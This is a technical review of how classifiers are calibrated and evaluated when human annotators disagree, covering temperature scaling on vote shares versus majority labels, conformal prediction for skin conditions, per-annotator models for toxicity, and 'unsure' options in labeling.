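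Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that there is no best temperature above zero when the network's top answer matches the label on every item in the calibration set. A single mismatch is enough to create one. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 so that the correction can never make a model more confident.

Tao and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data. They generated points on a plane in three clusters and trained a small network to sort them into three classes. The two outer clusters were unambiguous. In the middle cluster, 70 percent of annotators would choose one class and 30 percent another, so the majority label was always the first class. Temperature scaling on majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which made the network more confident. Its calibration error fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percent when measured against majority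 labels, but rose from 6.26 to 9.64 percent when measured against the split among annotators. The correction would therefore have appeared to work if the network had been checked only against majority labels. Two other standard corrections gave almost the same result, and the remaining error was concentrated in the middle cluster.

Tao and colleagues also prove two propositions under simplifying assumptions. The first concerns a group of ambiguous items that all have the same majority label, which a share q of annotators chose, and assumes that the model already gives this label a probability above q on every item. The best temperature for majority labels is then lower than the best temperature for vote shares. On these items, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss against the majority label, but the loss against the vote shares is lowest when confidence is near q, which requires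 a higher temperature. Both temperatures can still be above 1. For one network on the CIFAR-10H photographs, the best temperature was 2.03 for majority labels and 3.18 for vote shares.

The second proposition is that, after a model's confidence is corrected with majority labels, the gap between that confidence and the share of annotators who agree with the model does not shrink as disagreement grows, and usually widens. This assumes that the majority's share falls as the entropy of the human answers rises, and that the model is about equally confident whether or not people disagree. The second assumption is weaker, because if the model's confidence fell in step with the majority's share, the gap would not grow. The measurements fit the prediction fairly well. On CIFAR-10H, the gap rose from about 2 points on nearly unanimous photographs to about 18 on the most disputed ones. On the ChaosNLI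 sentence pairs, it was between 19 and 25 points throughout and highest for the most disputed pairs.

### Fitting the temperature to people's answers

The simplest remedy is to keep temperature scaling but choose the temperature that minimizes the loss against the annotators' vote shares. If vote shares aren't available, the answer of one randomly chosen annotator per item can be used instead. On CIFAR-10H, this gave an average temperature of 3.17, compared with 3.18 for the full vote shares of about 51 annotators. The randomness in these single answers averages out because temperature scaling fits only one number, whereas a large network could memorize it. For this purpose, a calibration set labeled by one randomly chosen annotator per item is better than one with a panel's majority labels, even though the panel's labels cost more.

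Tao and colleagues also propose a variant for projects that have only majority labels. It calculates the average probability that the model gives to all answers other than the majority label, and spreads that amount evenly over all the answers, including the majority label. If the model gives the majority label 80 percent on average and there are two answers, every target becomes 90–10. The temperature that fits these softened targets is higher than the one that fits the majority labels.

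This variant estimates people's uncertainty from the model's uncertainty. When a network is nearly certain of every answer, the probability it assigns to labels other than the majority label is, on average, about equal to its error rate. If such a network always picked the majority's answer, the variant would have almost no uncertainty to spread across the labels, however much people disagreed.

The most flexible method tested, Dirichlet calibration, computes each new score as a weighted sum of all the old scores plus a constant. It can learn, for example, that people often confuse cats with dogs but seldom with trucks. With ten possible answers, it has 110 numbers to fit, while temperature scaling has only one and can't change the model's top answer as Dirichlet calibration can.

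The researchers tested two networks on each of four datasets. The table gives the calibration error against annotators, in percentage points:

| Dataset and network | No correction | Temperature, majority labels | Temperature, vote shares | Temperature, one random annotator | Temperature, softened majority labels | Dirichlet, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
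| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.8 | 10.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 36.0 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 21.3 | 17.0 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.6 | 22.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 37.6 | 24.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 3.2 |

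Unlike in the toy experiment, temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the error in all eight tests. These networks were so overconfident that even fitting to majority labels gave a temperature above 1, though it was too low to remove all the overconfidence. Dirichlet calibration on vote shares cut the remaining error by 55 to 87 percent. Most of that improvement came from the change of labels, since a single temperature fitted to vote shares achieved nearly as much. Dirichlet calibration fitted to majority labels did worse than ordinary temperature scaling in seven of the eight tests. Adding more data with majority labels didn't help either, whereas about 250 photographs with vote shares were enough to bring the error on CIFAR-10H below 2 points.

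The variant with softened majority labels cut the error by 9 to 77 percent. It did worst on the second ISIC network, where it produced a temperature of 3.98 instead of the 2.68 indicated by the vote shares.

The two skin-image datasets, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, provide weaker evidence because their annotators were simulated. No public record shows how several dermatologists judged each ISIC photograph, so the researchers simulated nine dermatologists using typical confusion rates. If the reference diagnosis was melanoma, each simulated dermatologist answered "melanoma" 73 percent of the time and "mole" 14 percent of the time, however clear or blurred the photograph was. These tests therefore cannot show whether a method recognizes ambiguous photographs. They may also favor Dirichlet calibration, which suits confusions that depend only on the category. On the two datasets with real annotators,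 Dirichlet calibration's improvement was 71 to 84 percent.

Majority labels are still right for predicting a panel's verdict, although Tao and colleagues think the conflict between the two standards seldom matters in practice.

### Evidence from other models

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, repeated the comparison with three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each half of ChaosNLI. The temperature that best fitted the vote shares was higher than the one fitted to single labels in all nine cases, by a factor of about 1.3 for images and 2.2 to 3.5 for sentence pairs. The squared distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares was larger with the lower temperature, by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for sentence pairs.

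The large figure for language probably overstates the effect of the labels. Dogah fitted one temperature to a separate validation set and the other to ChaosNLI pairs, which are unusually hard because an earlier panel had disagreed on every one of them. In five of the six language tests, the temperature fitted to vote shares also gave a lower calibration error against the majority labels. That would be surprising if the type of label were the only difference. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting every method to the same items.

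Temperature scaling can also pull a real model away from its annotators, as it did in the toy experiment. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced one model's calibration error against the top label from 0.193 to 0.079, but increased its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the annotators, from 0.490 to 0.528. For simpler models trained on soft labels, both measures could improve. Whether temperature scaling does harm therefore depends on how the model's confidence compared with the annotators' answers before the correction.

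### One temperature for clear and ambiguous items

Suppose a network gives two photographs the same scores, 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Everyone calls the first one a cat, but only 60 percent of people call the second one a cat. Any temperature gives both photographs the same probability of "cat". The best compromise is a temperature of 1.44, which makes that probability 80 percent, 20 points too low for the first photograph and 20 points too high for the second. The calibration error against annotators would still be zero because these two errors cancel.

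Tao and colleagues tested a method that gives each item its own temperature, predicted from four features of its scores, such as the gap between the top two probabilities. It did slightly worse than a single temperature in all eight tests. They had fitted it to majority labels, however, and didn't try vote shares, which might work better. Even with vote shares, it would give the two cat photographs the same temperature, because their scores are identical.

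Temperature scaling is even more limited for networks that have memorized their training labels. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, consider categories that partly overlap, so some items are equally likely to belong to either of two. If a network has memorized one label per item and its scores change little between neighboring items, it will assign nearly all the probability to one category in the overlap. A high temperature reduces that probability but spreads the rest over all the categories instead of just the two plausible ones. With 100 categories, the probabilities move towards 1 percent each, when they should be 50 percent for each of the two plausible categories.

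Chidambaram and Ge prove that if the overlap is substantial and there are many categories, even the best temperature, chosen using the true probabilities, does no better than random guessing. A modified version of mixup, the training method that blends items and their labels, avoids this failure for some of these distributions. The proof has little bearing on yes-or-no questions, where there are no other categories that probability could be assigned to.

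### Prediction sets for skin conditions

A system can also list several answers instead of correcting a probability. A list such as "eczema or psoriasis" is called a prediction set when the procedure that makes it guarantees how often it will contain the label. The usual procedure, conformal prediction, also starts from a calibration set. Suppose a clinic has 99 labeled cases and wants its lists to contain the label 90 percent of the time. The clinic records the probability the model gave to the label in each case and uses the tenth-lowest as a threshold. For a new patient, it lists every condition to which the model gives at least that probability. If new patients resemble the earlier ones, the lists will contain the label at least 90 percent of the time on average.

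The guarantee covers only the kind of label in the calibration set. If 60 percent of dermatologists would diagnose eczema and 40 percent psoriasis, a list containing only eczema always includes the majority label but includes a randomly chosen dermatologist's diagnosis only 60 percent of the time. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured this shortfall on 1,949 real cases with 419 possible skin conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the plausible conditions for each case. The researchers turned the rankings into weights, with a dermatologist's second choice counting half as much as the first, and used the condition with the most weight as the voted label.

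Lists calibrated on the voted labels met the target of 73 percent coverage for those labels but covered only 62 percent of the dermatologists' weighted answers. Some lists left out serious conditions, such as melanoma, that experts had considered plausible.

Their remedy resembles fitting a temperature to a random annotator's labels. For each calibration case, they drew ten labels at random according to the weights, then set the threshold from all the draws. Average coverage of the dermatologists' answers then reached the 73 percent target, but the average list grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. A doctor has more possibilities to consider, but they include those that the vote had hidden.

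The mathematical guarantee is weaker than this result. It is the full 73 percent with one draw per case but only 46 percent with several, because the proof then doubles the permitted rate of misses from 27 to 54 percent. Stutz and colleagues nearly restore the full guarantee by setting aside some of the calibration cases for an additional correction. In every version, the guarantee is an average over patients, so the lists for the most disputed cases may still omit plausible conditions.

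Random draws also cannot recover doubt that the annotators never recorded. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) applied the method to telescope images and found that the annotators' habits had narrowed the differences in recorded disagreement among ambiguous galaxies. If the recorded answers understate the ambiguity, the lists will be too short. A biopsy may later reveal such a mistake about a skin lesion, but astronomers have no equivalent test for the shape of a distant galaxy.

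## Toxicity: soft labels and models of individual annotators

A model's confidence that a comment is toxic can only be compared with people's judgments, so the result depends on whose judgments a project collects. A soft label records how many annotators objected to a comment but not which ones. Some researchers therefore train models to predict each annotator's answers separately.

### Who finds a comment offensive

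In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English, and five contained swear words that did not refer to any group. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the prejudiced posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). So did people who valued unrestricted speech more (−0.39) and people who were more conservative (−0.37). But more conservative annotators found the swear words and the African American English more offensive, so annotators differed in more than overall strictness.

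A correlation of −0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Group averages also differed less than the correlations might suggest. On average, Black annotators rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators rated them 3.59. In a second study, where 173 people rated 571 posts with six raters per post, fewer of the links were statistically significant.

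A dataset about Brexit shows a sharper division between groups. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes how three Muslim immigrants to Britain and three people from a control group labeled 1,120 tweets as hate speech or not. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, all three immigrants labeled the tweet as hate speech and all three people in the control group did not. The soft label for such a tweet is 50–50, the same as if each group had been divided.

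Wording and context also affect whether raters agree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* gives the example of a comment that condemns men who call their girlfriends insulting names. Three raters found it inoffensive and two found it offensive, perhaps because it repeats the insults.

Five or six annotators are too few to show how opinion on a single comment differs between groups. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a larger collection of safety ratings to study such differences. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), it covers five kinds of concern, including bias and misinformation, and treats differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias. One part has 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. *SimBench* (2025) reports that 173 raters from the United States and India judged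 whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe, with "unsure" as an option and about 72 answers per question.

With 72 raters, the share who call a reply unsafe is a fairly good estimate of overall opinion, but comparing groups is harder. With 36 raters from each country, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 12 points between the two groups, so even this dataset can reveal only large national differences on a single conversation.

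### How much the text reveals

If disagreement depended only on the comment, a model could learn to predict it from the text. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* tested how well models could do this on three collections of offensive, hateful and toxic comments. The best correlations between the predicted and actual variance of the ratings were 0.39, 0.45 and 0.31, so the models could identify disputed comments to some extent, but far from reliably.

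The variance does not show whether raters took opposite sides, so the paper also defines an opposition index:

2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

Here P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of raters who chose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. The index is 0 if everybody chooses the middle and 1 if half choose each extreme. For the comment about insulting names, with three low ratings and two high ones, the index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. When the true index was close to 1, the models typically predicted only about 0.4.

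The shortfall may have several causes. Strongly divided comments were rare in the training data, and with about five raters per comment, one or two careless answers can look like real disagreement. Some of the disagreement may also come from the raters' politics or experience, which the comment doesn't reveal. A model trained on vote shares cannot learn how these affect the answers, because vote shares don't record who gave each one.

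The researchers also reduced the graded ratings to yes-or-no shares before training. The model still ranked comments by disagreement almost as well, with a correlation of 0.29 instead of 0.31 on the toxicity data, but its error in predicting the amount of disagreement roughly doubled. Yes-or-no ratings can therefore preserve much of the information about which comments are disputed while losing information about how far apart the raters are.

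### A separate output for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a single network to predict each annotator's label separately. The language model BERT turns each post into a list of 768 numbers, and a separate final layer for each annotator, called a head, uses those numbers to predict that person's label. If only annotators 2, 5 and 9 labeled a post, the loss is the sum of the losses for heads 2, 5 and 9. The post doesn't directly update the other heads, but their predictions still benefit because it updates BERT, which all the heads share.

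The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labeled for hate speech, about three per post. They compared it with a model trained on majority labels and with 18 entirely separate models. To get one answer per post, they took a majority vote of the heads or models. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags, with the majority label deciding which posts are hateful:

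| Method | F1 against majority labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One output, majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| 18 separate models | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared network, 18 heads | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

Separate models did worst, probably because each one learned from only one person's labels. The shared network did best, even at predicting the majority label, and took almost no extra time to train. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that majority voting adds noise, because two panels of annotators may give opposite labels to posts containing the same phrase. A head in the shared network can learn one person's consistent view of that phrase.

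The measure of uncertainty was the share of heads that predicted "hateful" multiplied by the share that did not, which is 0 when the heads agree and 0.25 when they are evenly divided. It tracked the annotators' disagreement better than the ordinary model's confidence did. But a network trained directly to predict disagreement did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47, so separate heads may not be necessary if the only goal is to find disputed posts. The measure averaged 0.17 when the heads' vote was wrong and 0.05 when it was right, though the heads also agreed on some wrong labels.

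Heads also need many labels from each person. The Gab annotators had labeled about 4,800 posts each. In a second test, on emotions in Reddit comments, some of the 82 annotators had labeled fewer than 100 comments, and the heads did worse than majority labels on four of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four of the six, although the score ranges largely overlapped.

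Giving one output to each group of annotators who tend to agree takes less compute than modeling each annotator separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that grouping annotators this way predicted labels better than majority labels or individual models did. Grouping pools the labels of people who have too few of their own, but it removes the differences within each group.

### What averaging throws away

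Separate heads can also help distinguish shared uncertainty from a population split. Let pᵢ be the probability of "hateful" from head i, and let p̄ be the average over all heads. The total uncertainty about a randomly chosen annotator's answer, measured as a variance, then has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The first part is uncertainty about each person's answer, and the second is the difference between people. Three sets of ten heads can have the same average but very different parts:

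| Probabilities from ten heads | Average | Uncertainty about each person | Difference between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Five at 80%, five at 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Six at 100%, four at 0% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |

Averaging the heads gives all three rows the same 60–40 soft label, so the rows can't be told apart from the average alone. Taking a vote of the heads discards each head's uncertainty. In the first row, every head gives "hateful" the higher probability, so the vote is unanimous and the disagreement measure used on the Gab posts is zero, even though every prediction is uncertain.

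Even a separate probability for each annotator doesn't prove that an annotator hesitated. The model's output for one annotator may be 60 percent because that person would waver over the post, or because the model has too little data to predict a firm opinion.

### Choosing whose judgments count

Even if a website can predict how individuals would judge a comment, its staff still have to decide whose judgment should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets them make this choice explicitly. They fill, say, twelve jury seats by specifying the kind of person for each one, such as a Black woman or a conservative. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the twelve ratings. It repeats this many times and reports the median result. The staff can change the jury for different subjects, for instance by adding women when a comment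 concerns women's issues, or ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

A separate head for each annotator was impractical here because the data came from 17,280 annotators, most of whom had rated only about 20 comments. The system works somewhat like a film recommender. It represents the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups as lists of numbers, and learns how combinations of these numbers predict a toxicity rating from 0 to 4. It can then use what it has learned about similar people to predict the ratings of someone who has rated few comments.

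On comments outside its training data, the system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for all annotators, was off by 0.90. A version given the annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. The ordinary classifier's average error was also larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). Modeling individuals reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62, nearly closing the gap.

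Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed the choices of 16. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original annotator pool. Using the juries changed 14 percent of the classifications, but this does not show that the new decisions were better. A website's owner could choose jurors to get a preferred verdict, and Gordon and colleagues describe their system as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor".

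The system can report both the share of jurors who would call a comment toxic and the share of sampled juries that would. These figures are easy to confuse, but when juries decide by majority vote, the second exaggerates how much people agree, just as majority labels do.

### How majority labels flatter a classifier

Testing a classifier on majority labels can hide how many people would reject its decisions. The Brexit tweets were one of four datasets in the 2023 competition. Another had 10,753 tweets with five annotators each, who were unanimous on 42 percent of the tweets and split four to one or three to two on the rest, in roughly equal numbers. A classifier that always gave the majority's answer would score 100 percent on majority labels. But it would agree with a randomly chosen annotator only about 83 percent of the time:

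0.42 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.6 ≈ 0.83

If its confidence were 99 percent throughout, it would look almost perfectly calibrated against votes while being 16 points overconfident against annotators.

Some of the disagreement in such a calculation is error, however. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) try to exclude this error by counting only each annotator's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked the same question many times. They estimate how often answers differ from the primary label from questions that annotators answered more than once.

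Repeated answers can be used to estimate how often annotators slip. If each answer to a yes-or-no question differs from the annotator's primary label with probability f, two answers from the same person differ with probability 2f(1 − f). If people repeat their answers 74 percent of the time, as in the repeat-labeling study by Abercrombie and colleagues, f is about 15 percent. An annotator who rejected the majority's answer may therefore have slipped, and the correction allows for this before comparing the classifier with each annotator.

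On a well-known toxicity task, the correction lowered the reported ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The 0.73 is for a hypothetical classifier that predicts every majority label correctly, so better training on majority labels could not raise it. The correction changed scores very little on tasks where people mostly agree, such as recognizing objects in photographs.

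Predicting vote shares accurately wouldn't remove this limit, because the website must still keep or remove the comment. If 40 percent of people disagree with that decision, a well-calibrated model can predict their disagreement but can't reduce it. Gordon and colleagues therefore measure how many people would accept the decision, not how well the model's probabilities are calibrated.

### Three models on disputed hate speech

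*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares majority labels, soft labels and separate heads on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7 percent of the 15,383 training posts.

The researchers trained three versions of BERT, each for three passes through the data. The first learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels. The third had a head for each of the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts, and its prediction was the average of all the heads' probabilities. Accuracy in the table means agreement with the majority label, and boundary posts are those on which annotators chose both "hate speech" and "offensive" but nobody chose "normal":

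| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate heads, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, boundary posts | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts voted "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence on boundary errors | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

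All three models were at least 22 points less accurate on disputed posts than on unanimous ones. The model trained on majority labels was also the most confident when it was wrong about a boundary post. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot fix the problem and that projects should change how they collect labels, for instance by rating harm from 1 to 5.

The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Suppose 60 percent of people would call a post hate speech and 40 percent would call it offensive. A panel of three splits two to one for "hate speech" with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and two to one for "offensive" with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288, so "hate speech" is the majority label in 60 percent of split panels. Even a classifier that always predicted the label most people would choose would match the recorded majority label on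 only 60 percent of posts with split panels, about the same as the 59.5 and 60.5 percent in the experiment.

Nobody knows how the wider population would divide on the HateXplain posts. If most of the splits came from one careless annotator, the best possible accuracy would be higher, and the models would be falling short of it. Three votes per post are too few to tell whether this happened. Some of the posts with unanimous votes must also be disputed in the wider population, because three people can easily agree by chance.

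Average confidence on errors doesn't measure calibration either, because it leaves out the posts that the model got right, and each model's average covers a different set of errors. In the 60–40 example, the ideal classifier would be 60 percent confident in every answer, including the 40 percent that the recorded labels count as wrong. Confidence of 71 percent would be too high and 49.5 percent too low. A model could get an even lower figure by being unsure about everything. To test calibration, the researchers would have had to compare confidence with the annotators' answers on all the posts. They also did not report how far each model's probabilities were from the vote shares, the measure on which soft labels usually help most.

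Several things could explain the separate heads' poor accuracy. Some heads had as few as 50 training posts, while the Gab annotators had labeled thousands each. Averaging the heads also discarded the differences between annotators, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment doesn't show whether the heads had learned individual views. They describe averaging as the original method, but Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had combined the heads by majority vote. Muhumuza and colleagues also couldn't test jury learning, because HateXplain has no information about the annotators' backgrounds.

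Better evidence that the annotators used different thresholds comes from HateXplain, whose annotators marked the words that justified their labels. On boundary posts, pairs who chose different labels marked about the same words as pairs who agreed, which is evidence against their having simply misread the posts. But an annotator who wavered between the two labels might also mark the same words each time, so the overlap doesn't show whether the annotators had stable differences of opinion or were hesitating.

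The title's claim about "minority values" goes further than this evidence. Of the 950 disputed test posts, 42.6 percent were boundary posts. That is a moderate concentration, since an even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would have given each pair at most a third. It may arise partly because "offensive" lies between the other two labels. The main significance test compares how often annotators disagreed on posts voted hateful, offensive and normal, so it does not test for this concentration.

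### Results from open competitions

A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements has compared many more methods, but only the 2023 edition tested them on offensive language. The 2021 edition had five datasets, covering subjects such as grammar, humor and photographs. Uma and colleagues report that only one team submitted results. The 2025 edition covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and sentence inference.

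In 2023, thirty teams predicted vote shares for hateful tweets about Brexit, sexist tweets in Arabic, abuse of chatbots, and offensive tweets on three political topics. The organizers ranked them by cross-entropy with the annotators' shares, where lower is better. The table gives the results for a few teams and for a baseline that always chose the dataset's most common label:

| Team | Method | Overall rank | Brexit | Arabic | Chatbots | Three topics |
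|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duxy | soft labels | 1 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| chencheng498 | soft labels | 2 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| University at Buffalo | annotator models and features | 8 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| iLab | one head per annotator | 20 | 0.76 | 1.89 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Baseline | most common label | 30 | 2.72 | 8.91 | 3.48 | 7.39 |

Soft labels have the best record on offensive language in these competitions, but the ranking is not a controlled comparison. None of the top seven teams published a full description of its system. Some of the lowest-ranked teams also used soft labels, so implementation clearly mattered as well as method. One team, SafeWebUH, got a lower cross-entropy on the Brexit tweets by predicting each annotator's label and then combining the predictions than by training on soft labels.

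Even the best scores left room for improvement. The winning score on the three-topic tweets was 0.47. If annotators disagreed as much on the test tweets as on the full dataset, the entropy of their answers accounts for about 0.34 of that score, which leaves a KL divergence of about 0.13.

The results also show that systems can match majority labels about equally well but differ greatly in overconfidence. On the three-topic tweets, the teams babysong and CICL_DMS had almost the same F1 against majority labels, 79.3 and 78.9, but their cross-entropies were 2.67 and 0.53. A cross-entropy of 2.67 means that babysong's system often gave almost no probability to answers that annotators had chosen. Leonardelli and colleagues also found that the 14 best systems failed to predict the majority label 46 percent of the time on the most disputed items. The organizers had broken ties at random, so no system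 could be expected to be right more than half the time on evenly divided items.

The 2025 competition gives more support to modeling individuals, though on other tasks. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top three teams all predicted individual annotators' answers first and then built the soft labels from them. The winner, Opt-ICL, gave a large language model examples of the annotator's earlier labels along with each new item. These examples improved its predictions considerably, while age, gender and other demographics added almost nothing. This agrees with the jury-learning result that individuals differ in ways their groups don't explain.

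The advantage was smaller on irony, the task closest to offensive language. PromotionGo, a team that used no information about annotators, tied with Opt-ICL at predicting vote shares. Opt-ICL got 28.9 percent of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for always guessing the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. The competition did not test predictions about new people, because all the annotators in the test data had also appeared in the training data. Websites mostly need to predict the reactions of people who have never labeled anything for them.

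## Letting annotators and models decline to answer

When nobody can reliably predict how people will judge a post, annotators can decline to label it, and a trained model can decline to classify it. Both are called abstention. An annotator's "unsure" keeps information in the training data that a forced choice would have lost. A model's abstention passes the case to someone else without changing the data or the model's probabilities, so it helps only if the model's confidence is low on the cases that are actually doubtful.

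### What an "unsure" answer records

Being unsure is different from choosing a middle answer. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) reproduces the ChaosNLI form, on which "neither" meant that the first sentence leaves open whether the second is true, not that the annotator couldn't decide. Similarly, a person who chooses to "flip a coin" in a moral dilemma may be sure that both options are equally good.

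An "unsure" answer can have several causes, such as a blurred photograph or an unfamiliar slang word, so a builder who wants to know the cause also has to ask for a reason.

Converting "unsure" answers into probabilities can also erase the annotator's doubt. In their study of digits, Pavlovic and colleagues counted a "yes" to a digit as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5, then turned each person's answers into probabilities. Someone who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributes 67 percent for 4 and 33 percent for 9. But someone who answers "unsure" to 4 and "no" to everything else contributes 0.5 / 0.5, or 100 percent for 4, just as a certain person would. The soft label therefore records an annotator's doubt only when they consider more than one digit possible. Pavlovic and colleagues avoided this loss by keeping the share of annotators who had answered "unsure" as a separate figure.

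### Forms with and without the option

The main objection to an "unsure" button is that people will use it to avoid thinking. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer instead of weighing all the options. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) notes that some respondents go further and give false answers to shorten a survey. An "unsure" option can also hide unpopular opinions, as earlier research found for questions about racial integration.

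*Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) describes the most direct test on labeling, an experiment that offered a "don't know" option to half of the annotators. Fewer than 3 percent chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. This suggests that annotators didn't use the option to avoid work, but it also means that the option captured very little doubt. In another project the paper describes, annotators marked "uncertain" more often in some kinds of text than in others, and a model had more trouble with the same kinds. Use of the option depends on the material and on how it is offered. Annotators chose "unsure" far more often for the blended digits, although they had ten chances per image to do so.

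In a larger experiment, *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a randomly chosen half the option to answer "don't know". People with less political knowledge were more likely to choose it. Those who had the option but still gave an opinion were surer of their answers than people who didn't have it. On some issues the option changed estimated support, generally by one to three percentage points. One participant, who was asked about the estate tax first with the option and later without it, wrote that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

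Elkjær and Wlezien expected people without an opinion to guess, which would pull the results towards 50–50. Suppose 60 of 100 people have a view and 48 of them, or 80 percent, say yes. If the other 40 must answer and guess at random, 20 of them say yes, and the total falls to 68 percent. The forced choice then makes opinion look more divided than it is among people who have one. It makes opinion look more united only when unsure people lean the same way and all give the answer they think is more likely. A forced choice can therefore move a soft label towards 50–50 or away from it.

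Paying workers only for labels encourages them to guess, much as training that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages a language model to guess. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) argues that a project should therefore pay for "unsure" answers as well, but the same budget then buys fewer labels. If workers choose "unsure" a fifth of the time, a budget for 1,000 answers yields 800 labels.

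The option also relies on people knowing when they are unsure. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews several studies in which annotators judged their own confidence fairly reliably, but warns that unskilled people tend to overestimate their ability, so the people who most need the option may not use it. The polling experiment found the opposite pattern, perhaps because people notice more easily that they have never heard of a tax than that they have misread a sarcastic comment.

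### How to train on "unsure"

Suppose that ten annotators judge a comment. Four say it is offensive, one says it is not and five are unsure. A dataset builder can handle this in at least four ways:

| Treatment | Training target |
|---|---|
| Drop the comment | none |
| Drop only the "unsure" answers | 80% offensive, 20% not |
| Split each "unsure" between the two answers | 65% offensive, 35% not |
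| Make "unsure" a third answer | 40% offensive, 10% not, 50% unsure |

If half of the annotators answer "unsure" and the rest agree, dropping the "unsure" answers produces a confident target. Counting each "unsure" as half a yes and half a no keeps the doubt but makes it look like disagreement, because ten unsure annotators produce the same 50–50 target as five who are certain of yes and five who are certain of no. Only keeping "unsure" as a third label distinguishes shared uncertainty from disagreement.

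A model trained with a third answer learns to predict when people will be unsure rather than when it will make a mistake. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) raises this objection using the example of tumors labeled malignant, benign or "abstention". People looking at the images often can't tell which ones a program will get wrong. A rare kind of tumor may look obvious to a specialist and still be unlike anything in the training data. Labeling cases for abstention by hand also takes a lot of time.

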